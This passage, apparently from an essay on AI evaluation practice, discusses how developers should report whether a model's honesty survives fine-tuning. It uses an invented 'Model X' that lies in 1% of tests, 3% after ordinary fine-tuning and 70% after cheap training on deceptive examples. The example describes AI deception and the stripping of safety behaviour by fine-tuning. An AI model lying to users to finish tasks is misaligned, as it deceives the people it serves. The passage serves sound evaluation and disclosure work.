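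The deployment position spares closed developers from pointless tests. But it would also let a developer discover that a model's honesty disappears after fine-tuning on ten examples and leave that out of its account of the model, because the current deployment doesn't permit fine-tuning. That seems wrong if there is even a fair chance that the result is evidence about the model's behavior in untested situations, or that the deployment will change.

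Treating robustness as a separate finding is the best of these positions. The deployment position is still right that the amount of testing should depend on how the model is released. A developer that publishes its weights should test far more than one that keeps them on its servers.

### One claim, rewritten

In an invented example, a developer claims, "Model X is honest with its users." Evaluators held 1,000 test conversations in which a lie would have helped the model finish a task, and the released model lied in 1% of them. They then trained copies on 20 ordinary business datasets, and the worst copy lied in 3% of the conversations. Another copy, trained on 500 examples of deception, lied in 70%.

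| Where robustness belongs | The claim rewritten |
|---|---|
| In the disposition itself | "Model X is honest within a budget of 1,000 ordinary business examples. It is not honest within a budget that allows 500 deceptive ones." |
| In a separate finding | "Model X is honest as released. Its honesty survives training on 1,000 ordinary business examples but not on 500 deceptive ones." |
| Only in claims about deployment | "Model X is honest on our servers, where nobody can fine-tune it." If the developer publishes the weights, it adds the results for modified copies. |

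Treating robustness as part of the disposition makes Model X both honest and dishonest, depending on the fine-tuning budget, and readers could easily quote whichever half suits them. A claim limited to the model as deployed is accurate, but it doesn't help a customer who expects to fine-tune the model next year. Reporting robustness as a separate finding keeps the ordinary meaning of "honest" and still includes the warning about fine-tuning.

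It also needs a proper modification budget, which is the limit on data, computing power and skill within which a safety claim is said to hold. A complete version might read:

"As released, Model X lied in 10 of 1,000 test conversations where a lie would have helped it finish a task. We fine-tuned copies on 20 ordinary business datasets, three times each, using up to 1,000 examples and $50 of computing per run. The worst of these 60 copies lied in 3% of the conversations. One engineer used a public set of 500 deceptive examples and $20 of computing to make a copy that lied in 70%. We did not test longer training, or training meant to make the model more capable."

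This wording gives the rate of lying without labeling the model honest, so readers can decide whether 1% is low enough. A customer who will use the model unchanged needs only the first sentence, while one who plans to train it on invoices also needs the 3% figure. The 70% figure matters most to whoever decides whether to publish the weights, because once they are public, anyone with $20 and the same dataset can make that copy.
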